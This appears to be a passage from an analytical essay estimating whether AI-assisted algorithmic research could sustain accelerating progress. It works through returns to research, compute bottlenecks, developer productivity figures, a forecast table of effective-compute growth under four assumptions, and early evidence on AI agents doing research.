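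No candidate field is as broad as a frontier model, and the record of a single game or solver doesn't show the bottlenecks that breadth creates. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the compute, and AI makes the second part ten times as efficient but can't improve the first. Total compute falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain, and no further improvement to the second part could raise the gain above twofold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses this kind of example to explain why progress might come in spurts. It adds that AI could speed up progress on tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code faster, while broader abilities lag behind.

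### Using data from frontier developers

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids borrowing from other fields. Published in September 2026, it calculates whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, by multiplying three quantities:

1. The return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so r is about 1.
2. The effect of algorithms on capability. Multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
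3. The effect of capability on research effort, meaning the proportional increase that one more point brings.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. With an r of 1, each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

The observed figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still doubtful that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% a point, and the product is only 0.56. Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such boosts and because research also needs compute. In a separate survey, technical workers reported boosts of 1.4- to 2-fold, and a twofold boost over the same 16 points would be about 4% a point.

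The conclusion still depends on r. At 9% a point, the product passes 1 only if r is above about 1.8. Progress would already accelerate by itself with the SAT estimate of r, but not yet with the chess or computer vision estimate. The r in the calibration also comes from dividing two growth rates, the shortcut that failed for Stockfish.

If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still grows threefold, then r is 2.1 and the product is about 1.2, just over the threshold. But Ho also thinks existing estimates of r are too high because they count gains from training larger models as researchers' work.

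Gundlach and colleagues' results indicate how large that correction could be. With their exponents, fourfold annual growth in compute increases the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 1.7-fold a year, without any new invention. If algorithms appear to improve threefold a year, that leaves only 1.75-fold for all other improvements, which would cut r from 1 to about 0.5 and the product to less than 0.3. Better data might avoid this limit, since an AI system could perhaps build better training tasks without a larger training run. Ho leans towards expecting strong compute bottlenecks, but still sees about a 15% chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a single year after AI research is automated.

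Experiments need compute too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Ho and Parker Whitfill, gives rough figures for a frontier laboratory: compute grows about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and compute accounts for two-thirds of the effect of research effort. These figures imply an r of about 0.96. If AI multiplied only the labour while compute stayed fixed, two-thirds of the effect would disappear and r would fall to about 0.32.

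### A worked forecast

The choice of reference class matters most if compute growth slows. Suppose training compute has grown fourfold a year and algorithms have improved threefold a year, so effective compute has grown 12-fold a year. Compute growth then falls to 1.5-fold a year. The table compares four assumptions about what happens to algorithmic progress.

| Assumption | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Time for a 12-fold rise | Algorithmic share |
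|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms continue regardless | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 20 months | 73% |
| Some gains depend on scale | 2.0-fold | 3.1-fold | 27 months | 64% |
| Compute limits all usable gains | 1.5-fold | 2.25-fold | 37 months | 50% |
| Algorithmic research slows in proportion to compute | 1.4-fold | 2.1-fold | 41 months | 44% |

In the first row, language models progress like solvers, whose developers can keep finding better methods while computers improve slowly. Even the history of solvers only partly supports this, since progress in linear programming slowed when its hardware improved more slowly. The second row combines the 1.75-fold gain that doesn't depend on scale with a transformer advantage that now grows more slowly.

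The third row uses the extreme case from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which training compute caps the gain from algorithms, so usable gains eventually grow only as fast as compute. In the last row, new ideas come from experiments, and growth in compute for experiments slows along with growth in training compute.

After five years, effective compute would have grown about 1,800-fold in the first case and 38-fold in the last. All four cases start from the same history and the same algorithmic share of 44%, so a forecaster can't use that share to determine which case to expect.

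The slowdown might also take years to appear. In the third case, suppose compute is eight times what the existing algorithms need when its growth slows. Algorithms then improve twice as fast as compute, so they take three years to catch up. During those years, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, as in the first case. After that, it grows 2.25-fold a year.

The second row is the most reasonable central forecast. Models kept improving in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which counts against the third row, although a reserve of unused gains could have produced the same result. The first row doesn't account for strong, though extrapolated, evidence that some of the largest gains grew with scale. Researchers might do better than the second row if a lasting slowdown led them to look for methods that suit smaller training runs.

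### What happens when AI does the research?

All these estimates of r describe research done by people, and AI systems doing research may have different returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared people and AI agents using a public contest to train a small language model faster. Interviews with contributors suggested that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. AI agents made their first improvements for less money, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

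The agents' results come from one run on one task, and newer models may keep making progress for longer before they stall. If the pattern holds, though, adding many AI agents as researchers would not have the same effect as adding many people. The agents would quickly find the easy improvements and then add little, so an r estimated from human teams would overstate the feedback.

Other evidence points to a growing contribution from AI. When Anthropic compared choices about what to do next in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The OpenAI figure measures only effort, so if algorithms haven't improved correspondingly faster, the return to research has fallen.

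An AI lab could replace much of this guesswork with an experiment. Managers could randomly give some research teams more labour, some more compute and some both, then compare how much each team improved its algorithms. Using AI agents as the extra labour would make the test cheaper and would measure the return to AI labour, which matters most for these forecasts.
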